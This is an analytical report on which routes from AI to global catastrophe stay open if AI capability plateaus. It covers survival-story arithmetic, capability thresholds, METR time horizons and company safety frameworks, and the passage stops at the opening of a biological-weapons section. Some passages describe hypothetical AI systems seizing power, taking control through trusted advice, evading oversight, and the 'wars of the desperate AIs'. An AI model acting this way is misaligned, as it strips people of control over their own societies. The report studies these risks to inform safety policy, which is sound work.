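# How capable AI must be for each route to catastrophe, and which routes a plateau would close

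## The argument from a plateau, and the routes it must close

Artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to a global catastrophe in several ways, which differ considerably in how capable the AI must be. Most scenarios that researchers discuss fall into four groups. In misuse, people who intend harm get help from AI, for instance with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. In war between states, AI in weapons and command systems makes a conflict deadlier or more likely to start. In loss of human influence, AI gradually replaces workers, soldiers and officials until people have little say in how their own societies run. In a takeover, AI systems pursue their own goals and seize power against human resistance.

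A *route* is a causal path from AI to a catastrophe. A *plateau* is a lasting halt in the growth of the general ability of the best AI systems, though AI may still get cheaper, run in more copies and reach more people. Whether a plateau should reassure anyone depends on the route, even if an AI that never becomes much cleverer than humans would seem to leave humans in charge. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, lists under war both new weapons more destructive than nuclear ones and automated systems that miscalculate and undermine nuclear deterrence. Inventing such a weapon would take extraordinary ability, but a system with very little ability could miscalculate if someone had given it a place in the chain of command.

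### The two-premise argument

Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, give a plateau a central place in their account of the danger. They start from an argument with two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject one of these premises. Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways to do so, which they call "survival stories". In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful. The first premise is false in both. In the other two stories, extremely powerful AI arrives but the second premise is false. Under alignment, the AI's goals keep it from destroying humanity. Under oversight, people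 reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Only one of the four has to hold, so the probability of destruction is a product:

P(destruction) = P(T fails) × P(C fails, given that T fails) × P(A fails, given that T and C fail) × P(O fails, given that T, C and A fail)

Here T, C, A and O stand for technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight. If each has an even chance of holding, the probability of catastrophe is 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, it is about 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is one in ten thousand. These are worked examples, and nobody has measured the inputs, though Cappelen and colleagues think it is hard to avoid a figure of at least 5%. If a technical plateau is certain, the first factor is zero and so is the whole product, which means that in this model a technical plateau closes every route at once.

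AI might stop improving for several reasons. Intelligence may not be a single quantity, in which case "more intelligent than humans in general" may not describe anything one could build. Another argument, which Cappelen and colleagues associate with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, is that enlarging language models will never enable them to plan. Developers may also run short of human text, and models may learn badly from text that other models wrote. Cappelen and colleagues reply that greater computing power has brought steady returns so far, and that AI may speed up its own improvement. They also consider a span of a few thousand years, over which a shortage of data seems likely only to delay progress.

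They also reply in a different way, accepting that AI may stop improving but questioning how capable it will be when it does. Even without superintelligence, millions of AI systems of roughly human ability, in charge of much of the economy and many weapons, could end up in a destructive conflict with people.

### A plateau defined by its result

Cappelen and colleagues build the height of the plateau into its definition. They define "extremely powerful" systems as those with whatever capabilities it takes to threaten humanity's survival. They read technical plateau "strongly", so that it rules out AI powerful enough to destroy humanity, whether through misuse by a terrorist group or by going rogue. On this reading, a technical plateau closes both routes more or less by definition, and the hard question is whether a given halt in progress counts as one.

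Suppose AI stops improving at a level where it could never outmanoeuvre a government but could guide a trained group through making a pandemic pathogen that kills nearly everyone. This is a plateau in the ordinary sense, but not a technical plateau as *AI Survival Stories* uses the term, because the systems are already powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. So a proof that language models will never plan years ahead would show that progress stops, but not that it stops early enough to count as a technical plateau. Most reasons for expecting AI to stall are similarly about general intelligence or planning, and they leave open how much harm is possible without either.

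In a footnote to the definition, Cappelen and colleagues imagine a terrorist organisation that is already very strong, and an AI that is not very powerful but adds just enough for the organisation to threaten humanity. They allow that one could then say a cause other than AI destroyed humanity, but they think the choice of label matters little, because their model has room for other causes. That is fair for estimating the total probability of destruction, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what a plateau would prevent, because a plateau would not prevent this catastrophe under either label.

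Overlooking the routes a plateau leaves open can substantially understate the risk. Even odds for each layer gave a risk of 6.25%. Suppose a plateau would close takeover but leave a 10% chance, a figure invented for this example, that misuse destroys humanity anyway. Since the plateau has even odds, this adds 5 percentage points, for a total of 11.25%. More than two fifths of that risk would come from futures in which AI had stalled, which the original calculation treated as safe.

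A plateau closes only the routes that require more ability than the best AI has, so it closes every route only if it comes below the lowest requirement. Otherwise, some routes stay open for as long as the plateau lasts. These requirements can change even after AI ability stops growing, because they depend on who uses the AI, how widely it runs and what defences exist.

Cappelen and colleagues write that if there is a strong technical plateau, avoiding doom requires very little of us, and safety research can turn to less dramatic problems such as accidents, misinformation and enfeeblement. This advice is sound if progress halts before AI is capable enough for any route to catastrophe. If progress halts at a level that leaves biological misuse possible, the advice would be dangerous, and the people following it might not find out in time.

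In a reply in the same journal, Vredenburgh borrows Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, in which an agent with central control causes an abrupt disaster, and accumulative risks, which weaken many connected systems until a shock makes them collapse. Her model for an accumulative risk is a financial crisis. No single bank is powerful enough to cause one, but the financial system loses resilience over years of small changes and then fails. She argues that if widespread AI creates a risk like that, limits on how capable AI agents can become do not remove it.

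In their response to the critics, Cappelen and colleagues hold to the definition. They argue that if relatively low-powered AI led to human extinction over hundreds of years, that would not count as a technical plateau, since the AI was evidently powerful enough to cause extinction given that much time. This keeps the definition consistent, but it makes the height at which a technical plateau must occur depend on how much damage weak systems can do over centuries. Nobody knows how much that is, so some existing system may already be above that height.

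They also concede that the United States and China might fall into nuclear conflict because of an AI race "without ever developing powerful AIs". They reasonably limit the paper to how humanity could survive AI, and don't try to list every way it might fail to. But this route requires almost no AI capability, because the belief that AI will become powerful is enough to drive a race. A plateau could remove that motive only if both governments recognised it, and even then the weapons and the mistrust would remain.

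Dung suggests a better way to calculate the risk in such cases, although he offers it for another purpose. He would also count stories of destruction, such as misuse and misalignment (AI whose goals conflict with those of humans), and add their probabilities after adjusting for overlap. A partial plateau removes some terms from this sum and leaves others. For stories of survival, one instead multiplies the probabilities that each fails. Dung takes this product to give an upper bound on the danger, because it may overlook further ways to survive, and Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle. But the bound fails for a plateau in the ordinary sense. In the example above, the risk rose from 6.25% to 11.25% without any change to the four layers.

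A plateau that people impose can also fail to last, and the argument needs one that does. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, imagines that an alarming accident leads to a ban on AI research, funding dries up, and powerful AI arrives anyway, mostly by improving itself. By then the methods for controlling it are out of date, and humanity is worse off than it would have been without the ban. He compares this to nuclear power, where accidents halted research and, he suggests, left the world running older and less safe reactors. The scenario is speculative, and a ban might equally give safety research time to catch up.

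### How much of which ability

If a plateau's value depends on the lowest requirement, then whether AI will become superintelligent is the wrong question to start with. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, proposed asking instead about an AI that had the abilities needed to take over the world and no others. The usual argument, which he takes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* among other sources, is that AI could become superintelligent and that a superintelligence could take over the world. But superintelligence matters in this argument only because it is assumed to include the abilities needed for a takeover.

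Sotala calls capabilities that could do major damage *crucial capabilities*. He concentrates on three (social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare) and expects that there are more. For each one, the question is how much of it an AI would need to be dangerous, at whatever severity worries the reader. The answer varies with circumstances. For example, the skill in biological attack that would pose a major risk depends on how good the world's biological defences are. In some positions ordinary ability is enough, since whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war without superhuman intelligence.

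Sotala argues that an AI has to be strong only on the dimensions of intelligence that matter for the harm in question. This undercuts one reason for expecting a technical plateau, which is that intelligence may have many dimensions and no machine may ever exceed humans on all of them. That objection may well count against a general superintelligence, but it doesn't show that an AI will never be very good at finding flaws in software.

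An AI also needs less ability if people give it access to resources. Sotala points out that developers might release an AI voluntarily. It would then not need the high level of skill required to escape from developers trying to confine it, as it must in the standard story. A company could hand over decisions to an AI because its competitors have done so. An AI could also gain effective control of a company's resources while officially only giving advice, if the advice had always been right and nobody dared to go against it.

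Sotala then distinguishes two levels of advantage. A *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term, means having enough technological and other advantages to dominate the world completely. A *major strategic advantage*, Sotala's own term, is enough only to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, which he defines as a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths. An AI, or a group using one, could have a major strategic advantage without being able to dominate the world.

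An AI might act from such a weak position if it had rivals. Suppose, again only for illustration, that it would have a 5% chance of success if it moved today and a 20% chance if it prepared for another year, but that there is a 90% chance that another AI would move first during that year and shut it out. Waiting then gives it a 2% chance, so it does better to move now. Sotala calls one scenario of this type the wars of the desperate AIs: many systems, none of them enormously capable, defect at poor odds and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. None of them needs to be able to win, but the scenario does require AI systems that have their own goals and reason strategically about one another, which is a lot to assume.

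### Catastrophes sorted by the power of the AI

In the same year Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, drew up a map of the whole territory. Their grid sorts several dozen scenarios by two things, the power of the AI and who or what acts to bring the disaster about. Narrow AI is good at particular tasks. Young AI runs from about human level to somewhat above it, and mature AI has already taken over the world. A selection of the entries, with the columns merged, gives the idea:

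| Power of the AI | People err, attack or take a gamble | AI systems act, alone or for malevolent owners | Many actors together, or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI of 2018 | Accident in critical infrastructure; AI in dangerous biotechnology | – | AI speeds up work on other weapons of mass destruction |
| Narrow AI expected soon after | Wrong command to a robotic army; swarms of killer drones | Ransomware that improves itself | An economy that grows without humans; other global risks stay uncontrolled |
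| Young AI | – | AI kills humans for world domination; a doomsday weapon for blackmail | Robots replace humans |
| Mature AI | – | AI turns everything to one pointless goal | Cold war between two AIs |

The grid's dates are out of date, but its ordering is still useful. The dates rely on a 2017 survey that gave human-level AI an even chance by 2061, and in which about a tenth of researchers expected it as early as 2023. Turchin and Denkenberger treat the rows as stages on the way to superintelligence, each with its own dominant kind of catastrophe. Under a plateau, the last stage reached becomes permanent. The stages in the rows below it never arrive, but the risks in the rows above it remain.

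They examine one such halt, in which human-level AI arrives but technical difficulties or a permanent ban keep anyone from going further. They expect many of the dangers of narrow AI to persist, including sophisticated computer viruses, faster progress in dangerous science and the replacement of people by a robotic economy. Delay could make some of these dangers worse. For example, a virus guided by narrow AI becomes more threatening as people start using more machines that it could turn against them, even if the AI doesn't improve.

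They also count the absence of superintelligence as a danger, because without it humanity might be unable to stop thousands of amateur biologists from making pathogens. That argument works only if the superintelligence would have been safe to build, and anybody who accepts the second premise of the two-premise argument will deny that it would have been.

Turchin and Denkenberger collected scenarios and left estimating their relative probability to later work, so an entry in the grid's top row shows only that someone had described a catastrophe with weak AI. They play down some entries themselves, such as small killer drones, which they think would be more likely to add to global instability than to cause a catastrophe alone. Even so, the grid is better suited to questions about a plateau than some later schemes. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks drawn from many earlier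 lists, classifies their causes by who acts, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it comes before or after an AI system's release. It does not classify them by how capable the AI has to be.

### What counts as a catastrophe

This report has so far used "catastrophe" in several different senses. Turchin and Denkenberger reserve the word for human extinction or the end of civilisation, while Sotala sets the threshold at ten million deaths. Cappelen and colleagues define destruction as humanity dying out, its numbers falling drastically for thousands of years, or people losing the ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. They exclude the milder case in which AI systems hold political control but let people live much as they please.

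In this comparison, a *catastrophe* is global harm that kills at least ten million people or causes a comparable lasting loss. *Extinction* means that no humans remain alive. *Lasting loss of control* means that humanity, or nearly all of it, no longer decides its own future and has no realistic way to regain that power. It can happen without any deaths, and either AI systems or a small group of people could hold the power. Bales (2025) cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who counts a permanent dystopian dictatorship as an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) analyzes extinction separately and treats existential catastrophe as including several possible outcomes.

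The choice of threshold for catastrophe changes which routes a given plateau closes. Turchin and Denkenberger judge that a computer virus with some narrow AI in it would not cause extinction if it struck only one domain, such as civilian infrastructure. Extinction would need many such viruses, they judge, or one that could reach almost every computerised system. A plateau at the level of narrow AI might therefore nearly close this route to extinction, but not necessarily to a catastrophe defined as ten million deaths, because a long failure of power and food supplies could kill that many people and leave billions alive.

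Whether a loss of human influence counts as a catastrophe depends on the definition. If AI systems permanently ran governments and companies, and people lived comfortably but had no say, humans would have lost control, but Cappelen and colleagues count this as survival. Vredenburgh would widen their definition of catastrophe to include a future in which people live on at an unacceptably low level of well-being. Cappelen and colleagues accept that they left this out but doubt that it is likely, because competition for resources that pushed people down to subsistence would probably push them below it.

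Sotala notes that a catastrophe that killed only a fraction of humanity could weaken institutions and make coordination harder, so the next AI project to get out of control would do more damage. A plateau that closes the direct path to extinction may leave this indirect one open.

Cappelen and colleagues say that readers who care more about catastrophe, meaning the deaths of millions or more, can substitute it for destruction and still follow the argument. The reasoning still holds, but the technical plateau would have to be lower. "Extremely powerful" now means powerful enough to cause millions of deaths, so scientific barriers would have to stop AI before it reached that point. An argument that AI will never be able to exterminate humanity gives no reason to think that barriers would stop it that early.

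## How to state the capability a route needs

Naming a kind of system, such as an AI as good as a professional hacker, is not enough to state what a route needs, because the answer also depends on who has the AI, how many copies are running and how good the defences are. The *minimum capability* for a route is therefore the lowest level of AI ability at which AI adds more than a stated amount of expected harm, given those three circumstances. In symbols, it is the lowest ability a for which

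H(a, u, n, d) − H₀(u, d) > τ

H is the harm expected in a year if people with resources u have n copies of an AI of ability a and face defences d. H₀ is the harm expected from the same people without AI. The tolerance, τ, is the most added harm that whoever does the calculation will accept.

The comparison has to be with a world without AI, not with last year's models. If AI stalled just above the minimum a route needs, each new model would add nothing to what the previous one could do, and a company that counted only the difference would report no added risk even though the danger remained. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that several use a similar baseline. They measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip at every company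 at once.

The definition also assumes that more ability means more harm, which is not always true. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates the risk that an AI succeeds at something people don't want from the risk that it fails at something they do want. A warning system that mistook a satellite launch for a missile attack would be dangerous because it was not capable enough. In such a case greater ability lowers the harm, and the minimum ability the route needs is whatever persuades people to rely on the system. Better AI may also help defenders more than attackers. So a route can open at one level of ability and close at a higher one, and a plateau between the two would keep it open.

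### Attempts, success and harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, offer a way to calculate expected harm when people misuse AI. For each pathway to harm, they multiply three quantities:

expected harm per year = N × P × h

If N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm done by a successful attempt, then the expected harm per year is N × P × h. The harm added by AI is the difference between this product with and without AI, summed over all pathways. AI can raise any of the three quantities, because it may encourage more people to try, help each attempt succeed, or make a successful attempt more harmful.

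Most attacks have several steps, all of which have to succeed. P is then a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the chance that a step succeeds given that every earlier step did. This condition matters because a team that has managed a hard early step is probably skilled, and so has a better chance at the next one. If a step can succeed in either of two independent ways, with chances p and q, it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), so two ways at 0.3 each give 0.51. Anyone who overlooks one of the ways will underestimate the attacker's chances and overestimate the AI ability needed.

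Suppose a hypothetical attack has four steps, each with a 0.3 probability of success without AI, so the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.0081. A weaker AI raises the probability of success to 0.6 for two of the steps, and a stronger one does so for all four. The tolerance in this example is 0.1 added successful attacks a year.

| | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Added successes a year from ten attempts | Added successes a year from two attempts |
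|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.0081 | – | – |
| Weaker AI | 0.0324 | 0.243 | 0.049 |
| Stronger AI | 0.1296 | 1.215 | 0.243 |

The weaker AI is enough to cross the tolerance if there are ten attempts a year, but if there are only two, it takes the stronger one. The minimum capability therefore depends on the number of attempts. An AI that improved none of the steps but drew in thirteen more attempts a year would also cross the tolerance, since 13 × 0.0081 is just over 0.1. Defences shift the minimum too. If a new safeguard halves the chance of any one step, with or without AI, the added harm halves, and it takes twice as many attempts to reach the same total.

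Because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied, there is also a limit to how much AI can raise an attack's chance of success by helping with only some of them. If AI made two of the steps certain but the other two stayed at 0.05, the attack would succeed only 0.25% of the time. Anterola and colleagues apply this reasoning to biological attacks, where information may be plentiful while the physical work stays hard. They consider the limit temporary because laboratory automation is reducing the physical obstacles.

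A tolerance of 0.1 successes a year makes the arithmetic easy but is far too high for a real catastrophe. If each success killed ten million people, that tolerance would mean accepting a million expected deaths a year. With a tolerance of 0.001, the weaker AI would exceed it even if somebody made an attempt only once in 24 years. In this example, the choice of tolerance matters much more than the difference between the two AIs.

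Companies rarely state the figure. All twelve policies that Stelling and colleagues examined scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, partly because they use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Different kinds of harm are also hard to compare. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks on a scale whose top level meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. The researchers acknowledge that these may not be equally bad, and that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. Routes that end in lost control therefore have no agreed value of h. We can still ask what capability would cause that outcome, but adding its expected harm to a death toll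 requires a contested judgement about how bad it is.

### What the model can and cannot supply

Anterola and colleagues apply the model to cyberattacks. They estimate that public access to an AI model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year to a worldwide baseline of $500 billion. They describe the inputs as their own illustrative assumptions, and the baseline could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They leave out any help AI gives defenders.

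About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing, email fraud and ordinary malicious software. These many small losses add up to a large total, which could grow a great deal without including a catastrophe. Estimating the minimum capability for a catastrophe requires counting only the successes that reach the chosen severity, which leaves far fewer past cases to work with.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support a number. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that the yearly count of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed one succeed from start to finish, and the casualties are hypothetical. Experts can estimate the chance of each step, but there are no outcomes to check their estimates against. The equations still help show which estimates are missing and which steps matter most.

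The model also has a multiplier for access. It is 1 when a company lets the public use its AI through the company's own servers, and lower when only vetted customers can. It can exceed 1 for an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download, because users can copy the AI, alter it and remove its safeguards. The multiplier can keep rising during a plateau, as models at the final level of ability become more widely available. The number of attempts can also keep rising. Anterola and colleagues point out that once AI can carry out attacks without a person, the volume of attacks may depend on the AI rather than on the number of criminals.

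A statement of what a route requires has to give the ability needed, the number of AI copies and their access, the resources of the people involved, and the severity of the outcome. Each of these depends on the assumed state of the world's defences.

### One chance or many

How reliable an AI has to be depends on what happens when it fails. If a plan has 20 steps and any failure is final, an AI that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the plan 36% of the time. Raising its per-step accuracy to 99%, which would look like a slight improvement on a test of single steps, raises its completion rate to 82%.

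A weaker AI can be as dangerous as a more reliable one if it gets more attempts. Ten independent attempts with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance of at least one success, which is slightly better than a single attempt by the AI that is 95% reliable at each of the plan's 20 steps. To have a 5% chance per attempt at the same plan, an AI needs to get each step right only about 86% of the time.

Repeated attempts help only if they fail for different reasons. If the AI fails each time because of the same false belief, ten attempts are no better than one. Failures may also use up money or bring the police, and defenders who have seen one attempt are usually better prepared for the next.

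An AI can also recover from mistakes within a single attempt. Suppose it notices every failed step and can retry it once. A step that succeeds 95% of the time would then succeed 99.75% of the time, and the 20-step plan's chance of success would rise from 36% to 95%. So noticing and repairing mistakes may matter more than making fewer of them. But a retry only helps if the failed step did nothing irreversible, such as revealing the plan to the people it is meant to defeat.

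How much a plateau would help depends on these differences. If many people misuse AI separately, one can cause a disaster even if most of them fail. AI systems that tried to seize power from alert opponents would probably get few chances, because people would respond to the first attempt by shutting systems down and restricting others. A plateau at mediocre reliability would therefore hinder these systems far more than it would hinder the misusers. It would not stop the systems from trying, and attempts with poor odds can kill many people even when they fail, as in Sotala's "wars of the desperate AIs".

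### Experts, time horizons and indices

These calculations all require a way to measure ability, and perhaps the most natural measure is a human expert. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, asks what risks would follow if an AI had the mental abilities of a certain kind of expert and people could copy it, run it at scale and give it to many users. He has in mind an AI that, like a remote employee, can write code, hold conversations and use the internet but can't do anything that requires being physically present.

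The advantage of this yardstick is that researchers can study it before the AI exists. They can give novices a human adviser who communicates only by text, pictures and video, and see how far the novices get with a harmless task of similar difficulty. The result estimates how much an AI as good as the adviser would help them.

An AI that matches an expert can run in many copies, so it can do more work than one expert could. Karnofsky estimated that the top research teams at AI companies have no more than a few hundred people each, and that AI able to replace them could be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands more. For narrow skills in which AI might far surpass people, such as finding security flaws, he had to drop the comparison with experts and ask instead how much AI speeds up the work.

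METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures capability in units of time. It gives AI models a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. It then fits a curve that shows how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's *time horizon* at 50%, and METR also publishes the length at 80%. These lengths are in human working time, so a model with a twelve-hour horizon might finish a twelve-hour task in minutes.

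Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the progression at 50%:

| Model | Release | Time horizon at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | – | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the collection has few very long tasks, that many of their human times are guesses, and that the best models had come close to solving everything in it. Models have improved since. METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks in November, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on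 Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The title of the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, suggests that the difficulty remains, since it goes on to call those capabilities "harder to measure".

The choice between the 50% and 80% horizons matters because routes differ in how many attempts they allow. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that the 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate to the 50% horizon but is much shorter. Even the 50% horizon is stricter than necessary for someone who can make many attempts and recognise a success, but both are too lenient for a plan with one chance. An AI that must complete five tasks in a row will succeed at all of them only 3% of the time if each task is of the length it completes half the time, and 33% of the time if each is of the length it completes 80% of the time.

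Setting a route's requirement directly from the time-horizon scale is also risky. The scale can overstate the requirement, since a project that would take a human six months may not need an AI with a six-month horizon if people divide the work into short tasks and check the results.

In other respects, the horizon makes AI look closer to the requirement than it is. Witkin quotes METR's account of how its tasks differ from real ones. A computer can score all of them, none involves cooperating or competing with other agents, resources are seldom tight, and very few penalize a mistake. His conclusion that the results are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers or become dangerous is too strong, because some of the work in a cyberattack does resemble these tasks, and successive models do improve on the same kind of test. But his objection is serious for a takeover or a war, where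 much of the difficulty comes from opponents and from mistakes with serious consequences.

Records of real work support part of the criticism. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents in October completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If success falls steadily as tasks get longer, the agents would have a 50% success rate on tasks of about two or three hours, well short of the twelve hours METR had estimated for a model released in February. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that test results exaggerate what AI can do at work, and that the gap is widening.

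The two figures are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI counted what agents finished on their own, while someone who misuses AI can step in when it gets stuck. OpenAI's figures also rose quickly, from 23% and 13% in March. They are good evidence that a time horizon measured on a test doesn't carry over to other work, but weaker evidence that progress is slow.

Equal steps on METR's time-horizon scale do not represent equal gains in ability, even within METR's own tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Someone who expects a route to open after a certain number of further doublings has to consider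 where on the scale those doublings fall.

A combined index, such as the research group Epoch's Epoch Capabilities Index, is broader because it merges a model's results on many tests into a single score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR used Anthropic's version of this index to estimate that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real gains.

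An index is the most useful of these yardsticks for recognising a plateau because it averages over many abilities. It is much less useful for identifying which routes the plateau leaves open, because a score does not correspond to any specific task that an attacker or an AI needs to do.

### Uneven abilities

AI is hard to place on any single scale because it is much better at some things than at others. At OpenAI, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring the training of a model, 35% in launching it, and 25% in writing the code that runs finished models for users. All three are software work at one company, and a person good at one would probably have some ability in the others. The gap is wider between tasks with a checkable answer and tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of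 the tests useful.

Unevenness in an AI system's skills affects routes differently because the probabilities of an attack's steps multiply. Two systems could have the same average chance per step on the invented four-step attack but differ greatly in their chance of completing it. If the first system has a 0.6 chance at every step, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.13. If the second is certain to complete the first two steps but has chances of 0.35 and 0.05 at the others, the attack succeeds less than 2% of the time. An index that averaged the four skills would rate the systems as equal, though the first is seven times as dangerous on this route. On a route that needed only the first two steps, the second system would be more dangerous.

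A route may have no single minimum level of AI capability. If it requires several abilities, different combinations can be just sufficient, because strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. People can also fill gaps. A group with its own chemist doesn't need an AI that knows chemistry, so its minimum differs from that of a group without one in which abilities the AI needs, as well as in how strong they must be.

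Two plateaus at the same score on a capability index could close different routes, because AI can reach that score with different strengths. If AI stalled when it was excellent at software but poor at judging people, the plateau would be far more reassuring about political manipulation than about cyberattacks.

### Tripwires and company thresholds

A safety policy needs something more definite than a combination of abilities that might suffice. Karnofsky proposes *tripwires*, capabilities that would oblige a company to have strong protections in place and to delay an AI if it didn't. His six candidates are the ability to:

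- advise someone with a college education but no relevant expertise well enough that they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon;
- raise moderately resourced state weapons programmes to the level of a well-resourced team of top experts in such weapons as of 2023;
- bring a moderately resourced state's remote cyber operations up to the standard of the best intelligence services;
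- greatly speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws;
- make professional persuasion far more cost-effective, for example in votes changed per dollar;
- do all the work of the main research teams at a top AI company at similar cost, or otherwise greatly accelerate AI progress.

Several of these specify who gets the help as well as what the AI can do, so they come close to a minimum capability as defined above. The recipient matters because an AI that could help a state programme as much as top experts could might still be unable to guide a novice who makes mistakes no professional would make.

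Karnofsky chose the capabilities on the list by five criteria. There must be a plausible account of how the capability leads to harm, and the protections needed to reduce the risk must be difficult to put in place. Without those protections, the potential damage must be very high, which he takes to mean a real possibility of more than $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. The description of the capability must be precise enough to guide a demanding test, and the capability must be one that might arrive fairly soon.

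He calls the result a sketch, based on conversations with specialists and rough estimates of damage, and says the case for the two cyber tripwires is probably weaker than the case for some others. He also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

The criteria limit what the list can show about a plateau. A disaster costing $100 billion can be far less severe than one that kills ten million people, so an AI could reach a tripwire without opening a route to catastrophe. The list also covers only capabilities that might emerge soon, which excludes distant ones, however dangerous. Because it starts from what AI can do, it is badly suited to harm from people trusting AI too much or from AI slowly replacing workers. Karnofsky mentions planning, coordination and evading oversight as candidates for further tripwires, but he did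 not work them out, though a takeover would need these abilities.

One proposed test of whether AI has reached a tripwire is a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For weapons advice, the AI would guide an amateur through the whole of a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. This would be slow and expensive, but cheaper tests are enough while models do badly on them, because a model that can't answer textbook questions won't be able to guide someone through laboratory work. Once models pass the cheaper tests, only the limit eval is informative. Even a model that passes it may lack the dangerous ability, because a controlled test leaves out obstacles an attacker would face outside. Tests are therefore better at showing that AI falls short of the minimum capability a route needs than at showing that AI has reached it.

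A *company threshold* is a capability level at which an AI developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. Anterola and colleagues find that the companies' thresholds for cyberattacks differ in type. OpenAI's depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model adds expected harm at a severe scale. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, without either company having made an error. For AI that does AI research, Anthropic uses a rate of progress, which Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes as two years' worth of progress in one year.

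A threshold based on ability is easier to check, because an outsider can run the same test. But it leaves out how many people will use the model and how well defended their targets are, and the worked example showed that these can decide whether the added harm is tolerable. A threshold based on harm includes them and is closer to a minimum capability. It requires someone to estimate the harm, though, and nobody can yet do that with any confidence for biological weapons.

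A company's announcement that its model has crossed a threshold is therefore limited evidence that a route to catastrophe is open, especially since companies sometimes treat a biological threshold as crossed purely as a precaution. The lack of an announcement is even weaker evidence that a route is closed. Stelling and colleagues found that published policies concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and that most companies score close to zero on committing to look for risks nobody has identified yet.

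## Biological weapons: advice for novices and help for experts

AI could make a biological catastrophe more likely in two ways that call for different abilities. It could give someone without relevant training advice as good as a human specialist's, enabling them to make a weapon that experts already know how to make. Or it could help skilled people, in a small group or a state programme, make something worse than anything that exists. Karnofsky's tripwires treat the novice and the state programme separately, but company policies have not always done so. In the 2024 wording he quotes, Google's threshold concerned a non-expert and known threats. A model could meet OpenAI's threshold by helping either an expert develop a novel threat or a person with basic training make any threat, even if it was useless to the other.

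The companies' thresholds usually cover chemical weapons too. Chemical agents don't spread from person to person, so killing ten million people with them would take an enormous quantity. Biological weapons therefore matter much more at that severity.

### Where knowledge is the obstacle

A biological attack has five broad stages: planning, acquiring materials and equipment, laboratory work, production in a usable form, and release. AI helps most with planning, where the main obstacle is lack of knowledge. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera accepts that a language model can find obscure details and connect ideas across disciplines faster than any literature search.

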